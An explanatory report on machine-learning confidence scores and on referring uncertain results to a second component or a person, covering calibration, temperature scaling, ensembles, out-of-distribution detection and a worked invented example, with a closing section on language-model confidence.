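# Confirming uncertain machine-learning results with a second component or a person

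## What a model's output says, and what to do when it is in doubt

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a scanned form or a bank transaction, to one of a fixed set of answers. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values that engineers set by training the network on examples with known answers. For each input, the network produces a number for every possible answer, and the largest number gives some indication of how likely the result is to be correct. An organisation can act at once on the results with high numbers and have another model, a fixed rule, a second sensor or a person confirm the rest.

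Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives examples from several fields. An autonomous vehicle in dense fog can slow down or stop instead of relying on a degraded picture. A diagnostic model that is uncertain about a tumour can flag the case for a radiologist, and a lender can hand borderline applications to an analyst. These approaches depend on the model's confidence score reflecting how likely its output is to be correct.

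### From an input to a distribution over answers

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any real numbers, negative ones included. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For n possible answers with logits a₁ to aₙ, the number for answer i is

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ))

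If two possible answers have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, and the second 0.12, since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding 5 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. A difference of about 4.6 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.99.

The network is therefore best understood as a function from an input to a probability distribution over answers. In a later and much cruder step, software picks the single most probable answer to display and often discards the others.

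The reason to interpret a network's outputs as probabilities is the way engineers train it. Being positive and adding up to 1 doesn't make the outputs probabilities in any useful sense, since random positive numbers can be rescaled to add up to 1 too.

### Why log loss favours the true probability

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, called the loss, on the training examples. Classifiers usually use log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the number the network assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 if that number was 0.9, 2.30 if it was 0.1, and infinite if it was 0.

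Now suppose that among all inputs that look exactly like a given one, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Let q be the number that the network assigns to A. In 70% of these cases the loss is −ln q, and in the other 30% it is −ln(1 − q), so the expected loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

To find the lowest point, set the derivative to zero:

−0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) = 0, so 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, so q = 0.7

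The second derivative, 0.7/q² + 0.3/(1 − q)², is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. The expected loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.611 at 0.7, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. An overconfident output of 0.99 therefore has about twice the expected loss of an output of 0.5, which favors neither outcome.

Not every loss behaves like this. If the penalty were simply the distance between q and the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B), the expected loss would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Training with that penalty would push the network towards certainty whenever one answer was more likely than the other. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if its expected value is lowest at the true probability. Log loss has this property for any number of answers, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) proves the general case in one line using Gibbs' inequality.

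### Why the number still needs testing

The derivation locates the lowest point of the loss but does not show that training reaches it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the guarantee holds for a search over all possible functions, whereas engineers search a limited family of functions with a procedure that finds only approximate minima.

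They give an example in which even a very simple model goes wrong. The input is a single number x. Half of the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot reproduce these steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss misstates the probabilities badly. A model that output 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated, because half of all cases belong to class 1, but it would be useless because it would never separate one case from another.

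Large neural networks are flexible enough to avoid this problem, but they can be overconfident. Each training example usually comes with a single label, which is equivalent to giving one answer a probability of 1. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that such labels push networks towards overconfidence. Single labels did no harm in the derivation above because it averages over many cases that look alike. A network with enough capacity to memorise a small training set can treat every example as unique, and for a unique example with label A the loss is lowest at q = 1. Błasiok and colleagues give much the same explanation for the inaccurate probabilities of older image classifiers, which engineers trained to fit small datasets exactly.

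The direction of the error also varies. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older and three newer image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Earlier studies had found networks overconfident, but on photographs like those in the training data, the newer models were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence scores implied. The team measured the mismatch by grouping results with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. For ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, the average gap was 0.094, against 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer, although ConvNeXt classified more of the photographs correctly (86.2% against 81.8%). The pattern was different on four sets of medical images, where the type of architecture mattered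 more than the generation. A user therefore cannot infer from a model's age or accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

Sometimes a model's scores match the observed outcomes very poorly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network built to detect vehicles in images. Its scores obeyed the basic rules of probability, but a statistical test of whether they matched the observed outcomes gave a p-value below 0.0001. Anyone who wants to rely on such scores has to test them against cases with known answers.

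### The number does not come from a random draw

The network inside a language model also maps an input to a probability distribution, in this case over the next word or fragment of a word. A separate piece of code then draws one item from the distribution at random. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions because of this draw, not because of the distribution itself.

An ordinary classifier does not draw its answer at random. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that running a network again on the same input should always return the same result. Rerunning an unchanged classifier on the same input therefore does not check its answer. A score of 0.7 means that about 70 in 100 of the photographs whose results get that score should be classified correctly, not that the network would choose the same answer for one photograph in seven runs out of ten.

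In one sense, the failures still look random. Shifting a pedestrian slightly within an image may change the network's answer, and no engineer can predict which small shifts will do so. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare this with hardware, where the same component in what seems to be the same situation sometimes fails because of differences that nobody can observe. Engineers detect such failures during operation and react to them, and the two researchers see the confidence score as a detector of this kind.

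### Doubt in the input and doubt in the model

A low score can have two causes. The input may lack the information needed to settle the question, as with a photograph so blurred that a 3 and an 8 would look the same. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The other cause, epistemic uncertainty, can arise even when the input is clear, because the model has not learned to interpret it from training data that contained nothing similar.

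The distinction determines what kind of second look can help. A larger model or a more experienced person looking at the same blurred image is not likely to do much better than the first model. New information can help, such as another photograph, a reading from a different sensor or the customer's earlier records. Disagreement between people is often a sign that the input doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research has established that variation among human labellers carries information about the ambiguity of the task. If three careful people disagree, a majority reached by asking a fourth may still be wrong.

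When an object is unfamiliar to the model, a checker with broader knowledge, either a person or a model trained on other data, can use the information already in the picture. A second photograph of the object from the same angle would add little.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons for rejecting a result slightly differently. Novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike the training examples. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the correct relation between input and answer, and the researchers stress that more training data will not always fix this. Ambiguity can arise from the overlap just described, where identical-looking inputs have different correct answers, or from using the wrong type of model, for instance a straight line where the true boundary is curved. In the second case, a checker built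 on a different type of model could get the answer right from the same input.

A softmax score does not show which kind of doubt is present, and for unfamiliar objects it may show no doubt at all. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainties we can rely on* describes a model whose training images contained only dogs and domestic cats. Given a jaguar, such a model may well classify it as a domestic cat with very high confidence, since a jaguar looks much more like a cat than like a dog and the model has no third answer available. Softmax has to divide the whole of its 1 among the answers on the list. (The next section deals with scores that respond better to unfamiliar inputs.)

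### Accept, refer or fall back

In this report, the *confidence score* is a number meant to indicate how likely a result is to be correct; the simplest version is the largest softmax value. *Calibration* is agreement between this score and observed accuracy, so that about 90% of the results with a score of 90% are correct. The *threshold* is the score below which a result is checked before anyone acts on it. *Referral* is sending a result to be checked, and the *checker* is the component or person that checks it.

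Two ratios describe what a given threshold does:

coverage = accepted results / all results

accepted-case error rate = wrong accepted results / accepted results

The research literature, including Rabanser's thesis, calls the second ratio selective risk. The two ratios should be considered together because either one alone is easy to make look good. A system can have an error rate of zero on accepted cases by accepting only one very easy case a day, or reach full coverage by accepting everything.

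Each case ends in one of three ways. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the result and acts on it. If the score is lower, the system refers the case, and the checker confirms or corrects the result. If the checker cannot settle the case or does not answer in time, the system takes a *fallback*, an action chosen in advance because it is tolerable whatever the right answer is, such as slowing the vehicle down or holding the payment until morning.

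Much of the literature uses "reject" for both referral and fallback. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019), on machine learning in systems that control physical equipment, describes a "backup solution" that takes over after a rejection and may be a conventional program or a human operator. Referral and fallback are worth distinguishing because a radiologist who reads a doubtful scan answers the original question, while a car that brakes leaves it unanswered.

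### Readers of postcodes and cheques

Researchers had studied reject rules by 1970, well before neural networks were of much practical use. When the networks were later used to read postcodes and cheques, each rejection clearly added work, since a clerk had to deal with the item.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network on postcode digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Without rejection, it misread 3.4% of a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits, and all the errors were on handwritten ones. The team argued that a user cares less about this error rate than about how many items the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. They accepted a reading only if the highest output exceeded one threshold, the second-highest stayed below another, and the gap between the two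 exceeded a third. To reach 1% error, they had to reject 5.7% of all the digits, or 9% of the handwritten ones.

These rejection rates look somewhat better than they should because, as the team acknowledges, they chose the thresholds on the same test set they used to report the results. They attribute about half of the remaining errors to an earlier step that had separated the digits wrongly, and another quarter to wrong labels in the test data. Some of the rest involved digits that even people found ambiguous.

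*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes a cheque reader that went into commercial service and read several million cheques a day. The banks judged that automatic reading would pay for itself once a machine could read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and leave the rest to human operators. For each cheque, the system estimated the probability that its best reading of the amount was correct, given the whole image, and rejected the cheque if this estimate fell below a threshold. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had also misread 1% of these cheques but had rejected 31%, so the gain was entirely in reducing the operators' work.

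The 1% is a share of all cheques, since the three figures add up to 100. The error rate among accepted cheques is 1 in 83, or about 1.2%. The difference is small here but grows as the machine rejects more cheques, and it is not always clear which of the two rates a published figure refers to.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, classifies the same practice as "safe fail", a safety engineering category in which a system remains safe when it fails in its intended operation. Electrical fuses and boiler safety valves are examples. In machine learning, his example is the reject option, where the model gives no prediction and a human operator typically examines the case and supplies one. He has in mind applications such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, where a wrong result can do serious harm, rather than tasks like choosing which news story to show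 first.

Varshney also describes a weakness in the usual trigger for rejection. Classifiers tend to be least confident near the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the answer changes, and most confident far from it. This is reasonable where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the region where the classes actually overlap. Where there are few examples or none, the boundary's position depends on the model's built-in assumptions, and distance from it means very little. The jaguar lies in such a region. Varshney recommends sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the score.

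A blown fuse cuts the circuit, which is usually harmless, but withholding a model's answer is harmless only if somebody is there to supply one or the system can wait. A car at motorway speed meets neither condition unless it has a fallback.

### The running example

The following system and all its figures are invented. It handles 10,000 cases a day, each with two possible answers, and someone later determined which results were wrong. The last two columns show what would happen if the threshold were set at the lower edge of the row's band, so that the system accepted that row and every row above it.

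| Confidence score | Cases | Errors | Error rate in the band | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% | 70% | 0.20% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 1,500 | 45 | 3% | 85% | 0.69% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 900 | 108 | 12% | 94% | 1.78% |
| below 0.80 | 600 | 240 | 40% | 100% | 4.07% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 407 | 4.07% | | |

The scores are at least roughly calibrated. Accuracy is 97% in the second band and 88% in the third, and both figures lie within their bands. The lowest band runs from 0.5 to 0.80, because the larger of two softmax scores can't be below 0.5, and its accuracy of 60% also falls within that range.

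The 600 least confident cases make up 6% of the day's work but contain 59% of the mistakes, which makes referring them worthwhile. If every band had the same error rate of 4.07%, checking the low scores would catch no more mistakes than checking the same number of cases picked at random.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.95. The system accepts 8,500 results and refers 1,500 to a checker. Of the referred results, 348 are wrong, and the checker can correct them. The other 1,152 are already right, so the checker mostly confirms correct answers and risks making some of them wrong. Nobody checks the 59 wrong results among those accepted, so a better checker would not reduce their number.

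## Getting a confidence score that separates errors from correct results

At a threshold of 0.95, the running example accepts 59 wrong results without sending them to a checker. Catching them without referring more cases requires a score that ranks them below correct results. Good ranking is therefore the first requirement for a confidence score, and calibration is the second.

A confidence score can rank cases well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving a set of calibrated scores would keep the cases in the same order but make every score far too low. A model that gives every case the same score can be perfectly calibrated, as in the example from Błasiok and colleagues, but its scores don't help decide which cases to refer.

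### Measuring the order

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score ranks results. It plots the error rate among accepted cases against coverage as test cases with known answers are accepted one by one, starting with the highest score. In the running example, the error rate is 0.20% at 70% coverage, 0.69% at 85%, 1.78% at 94% and 4.07% at 100%.

The area under the curve condenses it into one number. Suppose the error rate is 0.20% all the way up to 70% coverage, and straight lines join the remaining points. Multiplying the width of each stretch by its average error rate gives

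0.70 × 0.0020 + 0.15 × 0.0045 + 0.09 × 0.0124 + 0.06 × 0.0292 ≈ 0.0049

A random order would have an error rate of 4.07% at every coverage, giving an area of 0.0407. A perfect order would put all 9,593 correct results first, so its curve would stay at zero up to 95.93% coverage and then climb to 4.07%, with an area of about 0.0008. The difference between the score's area of 0.0049 and this 0.0008 is the excess area, which measures how far the score falls short of a perfect order.

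The area averages over coverages that nobody would choose, such as 10%, and two curves can cross, so comparing scores at a coverage the organisation can manage is more useful. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that earlier researchers found that such areas also favour models that were more accurate to begin with. An alternative is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct result has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. In the running example it is about 0.92, if two results in the same band count as half a success.

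### Measuring the numbers

A reliability diagram groups results by score and plots the accuracy of each group against its average score. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap that Hekler and colleagues reported, with each group weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy of group − average score of group|

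The running example needs one more set of invented figures, the average score in each band.

| Confidence score | Share of cases | Average score | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |
| below 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.0048 |
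| All cases | 1.00 | | | | 0.0079 |

The lowest band is overconfident by eight percentage points, but it holds only 6% of the cases, so the ECE is still only 0.008. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band, is 0.08. Both figures depend on where the band boundaries lie, so a comparison between models has to use the same bands.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

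The largest softmax value requires no extra computation, because the network already produces it, but it may not be calibrated. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks gave good probabilities on tasks with two possible answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

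The team then varied one property at a time. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large values inside the network). Like Błasiok and colleagues, they suggest that the networks fit their training examples too closely, though they do not claim to have proved the cause. In one training run, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the network was already overfitting the log loss, so its answers became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable.

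Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / (exp(a₁/T) + … + exp(aₙ/T))

With logits of 2 and 0, the higher answer has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it, so the method also suits the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues found. The model's answers don't change because the largest logit remains the largest.

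To fit T, engineers freeze the network, run it on labelled validation cases held out from training, and search for the T that gives the lowest log loss on them. The search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. In use, the only extra step is dividing by T. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of values for a task with 100 answers, overfitted the validation set and left the same network with an ECE of 0.255, worse than with no correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective method for correcting a trained model's scores.

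### Asking several networks

Temperature scaling works with the output of a single network, whereas a deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. The networks' outputs tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and can differ more elsewhere.

Suppose the five networks in an ensemble give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40. The average is 0.78, although three of the networks would have passed a threshold of 0.95 on their own. Five networks that all gave 0.78 would have the same average but no spread. A wide spread suggests that the doubt comes from the model, while agreement on a middling value suggests that it comes from the input, and this difference matters when choosing a checker. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the spread as a score, adding up the variance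 of each answer's probability across five networks. According to *VOLTA* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro and Mori compared ensembles with three other methods in 2022 and found that ensembles separated the two kinds of doubt best.

Five networks take five times the computing and storage of one. Monte Carlo dropout requires storing only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and average the outputs. Unlike reruns of an unchanged classifier, each run uses a slightly different network. The amount of computing still grows with the number of runs, and the network must have been trained with dropout.

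Other methods need only one run per case. Fraunhofer's *How to teach an AI to question itself* describes two of them. In learned confidence, a second part of the network learns to predict whether the answer is right. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. Rabanser proposes combining the predictions of versions of the network saved during training, which avoids training extra networks but still requires running the saved versions.

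### What happens when the inputs change

Guo and colleagues drew their validation and test cases from the same source as the training data. In use, the data can differ from the training data because cameras get dirty or customers change their habits. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested how reliable the confidence scores of several methods remain under such distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on clean photographs and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested the methods on text, bacterial gene sequences and the Criteo advertising dataset, where they randomly replaced customer and advertisement categories.

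The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across these distorted versions for four of the methods. The median shows the ECE for a typical distortion, and a quarter of the distortions had an ECE above the upper quartile. k is the number of networks or runs, which was 10 for the ensembles and 128 for dropout.

| Method | Network runs per case | Networks stored | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | Criteo, median |
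|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | k | 1 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | k | k | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Every method got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling still helped on distorted photographs, but much less than on clean ones, because T was right only for the data used to fit it. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse. Ensembles did best overall, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters per layer did no better than the ordinary one, so the ensembles' gain doesn't seem to come from size alone.

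Even the ensembles were overconfident when the inputs changed. In the gene-sequence test, the researchers mixed bacteria from the training classes with bacteria from classes absent from the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the results with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. Good calibration on familiar test data is therefore weak evidence that confidence scores will stay calibrated when the inputs change.

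### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the design of common networks causes part of the problem. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and the usual layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

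If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, its path eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. There, the difference between any two logits is a straight-line function of α. If the difference for two answers is 0.5α − 1, the larger softmax value is 0.5 at α = 2, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20. It approaches 1 even though the input looks less and less like anything in the training data. The proof covers almost every starting direction, provided that no two answers have logits with identical slopes in a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

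Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the difference by T only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence. A threshold on the softmax value does not help either, because these inputs pass it.

The theorem requires inputs without an upper limit, so it does not directly apply to valid images, where pixel brightness is capped. The concern is more immediate for tables of figures, where a program might record an amount in cents when the model expects euros, making the value a hundred times too large. Software can at least refer any case with a value outside the range of the training data for confirmation.

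Hein and colleagues also found poor results on valid images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test photographs and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which matched none of its classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

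### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One response is to train the network to give low confidence scores to unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them, searching around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence. The share of house numbers that passed fell from 78% to 12%, and the error rate on familiar photographs did not rise. For photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, the share barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. The method slows training but requires no extra computation for each case in use.

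Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. A network turns each image into a list of internal values, called features, before it computes the logits. Engineers can store the average features of each class and how the features vary together, then compute the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class average. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the usual spread: if a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 lies three units away. With several features, it also accounts for correlations between them. Computing the distance takes little time compared with running the network. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that a multi-scale version of this distance performed best in its comparison.

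An input's distance from the training data is not the probability that the result is right, so it needs its own threshold. An input can be close to the training data and still be ambiguous, like the blurred digit that might be a 3 or an 8. A practical rule is to accept a result only if the confidence score is high enough and the distance is small enough.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many of these methods under one protocol, using the same type of network on ImageNet and averaging three runs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding which familiar photographs to reject. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in different ways, and the researchers suspect that how an ensemble is built matters more than the representation. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network at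 recognising photographs of an entirely different kind. Evidential methods did badly on both tasks.

Rabanser and Papernot's results are less favourable to the single network. They compared the largest softmax value, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful labels during training. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the excess area largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the area slightly, and ensembles reduced it most.

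The two studies agree that an ensemble can help, since some ensemble methods also beat the single network in *probly*, but they differ on whether the gain is large enough to justify using one. This may be partly because they used different measures. Hofman and colleagues used the whole area under an accuracy curve, which depends heavily on the network's overall accuracy, while the excess area removes most of that effect. The datasets also differ. An organisation with mostly familiar inputs could reasonably start with one network and measure how much an ensemble adds on its own cases.

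### Five reasons a score falls short

Rabanser and Papernot also ask where the shortfall comes from. Their benchmark is an imaginary selector that accepts every correct result before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, this selector has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a, and of a/c at any higher coverage c. The gap is the difference between that accuracy and the real one. In the running example it is 0.69 percentage points at 85% coverage, where the perfect selector would make no mistakes. They show that

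gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + optimisation error and shift

Bayes noise is the aleatoric uncertainty of the accepted inputs, which no confidence score can remove. The researchers showed its effect with photographs, where accuracy at each coverage level was lower the more human labellers disagreed.

Approximation error is the extra error of a model that is too simple for the task. In their experiments, the gap shrank as they moved from a small network to larger ones. (The formula they print for this term does not match their description. It charges the maximum error of 1 to a model that answers 0 when 0 is certain to be right, so the description is the safer guide.)

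Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with 99% of results correct, and half are hard, with 80% correct. At 50% coverage, a score that ranked every easy case above every hard one would give 99% accuracy. With the same model answers, a score that put equal numbers of easy and hard cases in the accepted half would give 89.5%, a ranking error of 9.5 percentage points.

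Statistical noise arises because engineers estimate the curve from a limited number of labelled cases. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The last term covers practical faults, namely training that stopped short of the best solution and real-world inputs that differ from the training data. The curve fell further below the perfect one on tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data.

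The sum is an upper limit, and its terms overlap. A wrong answer to an ambiguous case counts towards both Bayes noise and ranking error if its score was also too high. The two researchers acknowledge that a larger model may reduce approximation error and improve the ranking at the same time. The list is most useful for deciding what to try. For example, more labelled cases will not help if the photographs are blurred.

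### Why recalibration refers the same cases

If a correction replaces every score s with a new score f(s), and f always gives a higher number to a higher score, the results stay in the same order. At 85% coverage, the running example accepts the same 8,500 highest-scoring results before and after the correction, with the same 59 mistakes among them. The correction therefore can't change the accepted-case error rate at a given coverage or the risk-coverage curve.

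Recalibration does change the score at which the cut falls. With two possible answers and T = 2, an old score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. An organisation that recalibrated and moved its threshold to 0.81 would refer exactly the same cases as before. If it left the threshold at 0.95, it would accept only results whose old score was at least 0.997, and referrals would rise sharply. This stricter cut might well be a better choice, but the ranking would not have improved.

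With three or more answers, temperature scaling can change the order of two results, because softmax also depends on the logits of the losing answers. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their scores are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher. *Don't Collapse Your Features* treats the order as fixed, which is exactly true only for two answers. But such swaps require a particular pattern of logits, and researchers have measured only small improvements.

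Some corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every result in a band the same score, so the choice among tied results is effectively random. To improve the ranking, a method has to use information that the original score lacks, such as other networks' answers or the features inside the network.

Calibration is still useful. Adding up 1 minus the score over all accepted results gives the expected number of mistakes, but only if the scores are calibrated. Weighing the harm of a mistake against the effort of a check also requires calibrated scores.

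### Choosing a method and recognising a bad score

The largest softmax value is the natural confidence score to start with. Engineers can fit a temperature on one set of labelled cases and draw the risk-coverage curve and reliability diagram on another. Using separate sets avoids the flattering results that Le Cun's team got by choosing thresholds on their test set. If the scores rank correct results above errors and only their values are off, engineers may not need to do anything more. Scores for generated text need separate treatment because a correct sentence can be worded in many ways.

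If the confidence score orders results poorly, engineers can train a small second model to check whether a better score is possible. Rabanser and Papernot trained one to predict the main network's mistakes from that network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 it was barely better than the network's own confidence, so there was little left to improve. On CIFAR-100 it was clearly better than the softmax value, with or without temperature scaling, but not better than the ensemble's score. Where such a model does better than the existing score, engineers can use its output as the new score or try an ensemble.

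Five networks would mean 50,000 runs a day in the running example, which is easy for a server but may be too much for a small processor in a vehicle. Based on its CIFAR-10 results, Fraunhofer similarly recommended ensembles if the computing power is available and learned confidence otherwise. The results were less clear on traffic signs and handwritten digits, and they also varied with the network's design and with distribution shift. The institute concluded that no method is best for every use, so the organisation has to repeat the comparison on its own data.

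Several signs of a bad score are easy to check. The error rate may not fall as scores rise from one band to the next. Thousands of results may share a score of exactly 1.00 because software rounded it, so no threshold can separate them. Storing more digits may fix this. Blank pages, random noise or photographs of the wrong kind of object may score as highly as real cases. The most worrying sign is that accuracy on newly labelled cases falls over time while the average score stays the same. Deliberate manipulation can cause this, but so can something as ordinary as a dirty lens.

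## Judging the confidence of language models and agents

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so each possible answer has one probability. A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the probability of that sequence depends on the wording as well as the content. To decide which answers to refer, an organisation needs a score for the content alone.

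### The probability of a sentence

Each token has a probability given the input x and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence s:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France, but writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. No wording has a probability above 40%, although the model gives the same answer every time.

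Length causes a similar problem. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a sentence of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. Engineers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to remove this effect. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

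Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would give the chance that the model produces that answer, which is not the chance that the answer is true. Log loss pushes a language model towards the distribution of its training text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, a well-fitted model will repeat it with high probability.

### Restricting the answer to one token

The simplest way to remove the effect of wording is to make the model choose from a list. The prompt labels each option with a letter, and software reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. The running example has only two possible answers, so a language model could answer A or B, and engineers could calibrate those probabilities as they would for any classifier.

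Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used lettered options to choose a robot's next action. They found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B. Presenting the options in several orders and averaging the results should reduce this bias.

A related method called P(True) works for free text. The model generates several answers. In a second prompt, it is shown these answers and asked whether the most probable one is (a) true or (b) false. The probability of the token "a" is the confidence score.

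### Confidence stated as a number

A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence. This works even when the provider does not reveal token probabilities, but the number is generated text and needs testing like any other score.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested the stated confidence of an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When answers to 98.7% of the questions were accepted, 23.6% of those answers were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold cut the error rate to 9.4% but reduced coverage to 63.7%. The expected calibration error was only 0.018. Ortiz then gave the model 6 frames per video instead of up to 18. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and a score based on token probabilities also changed little.

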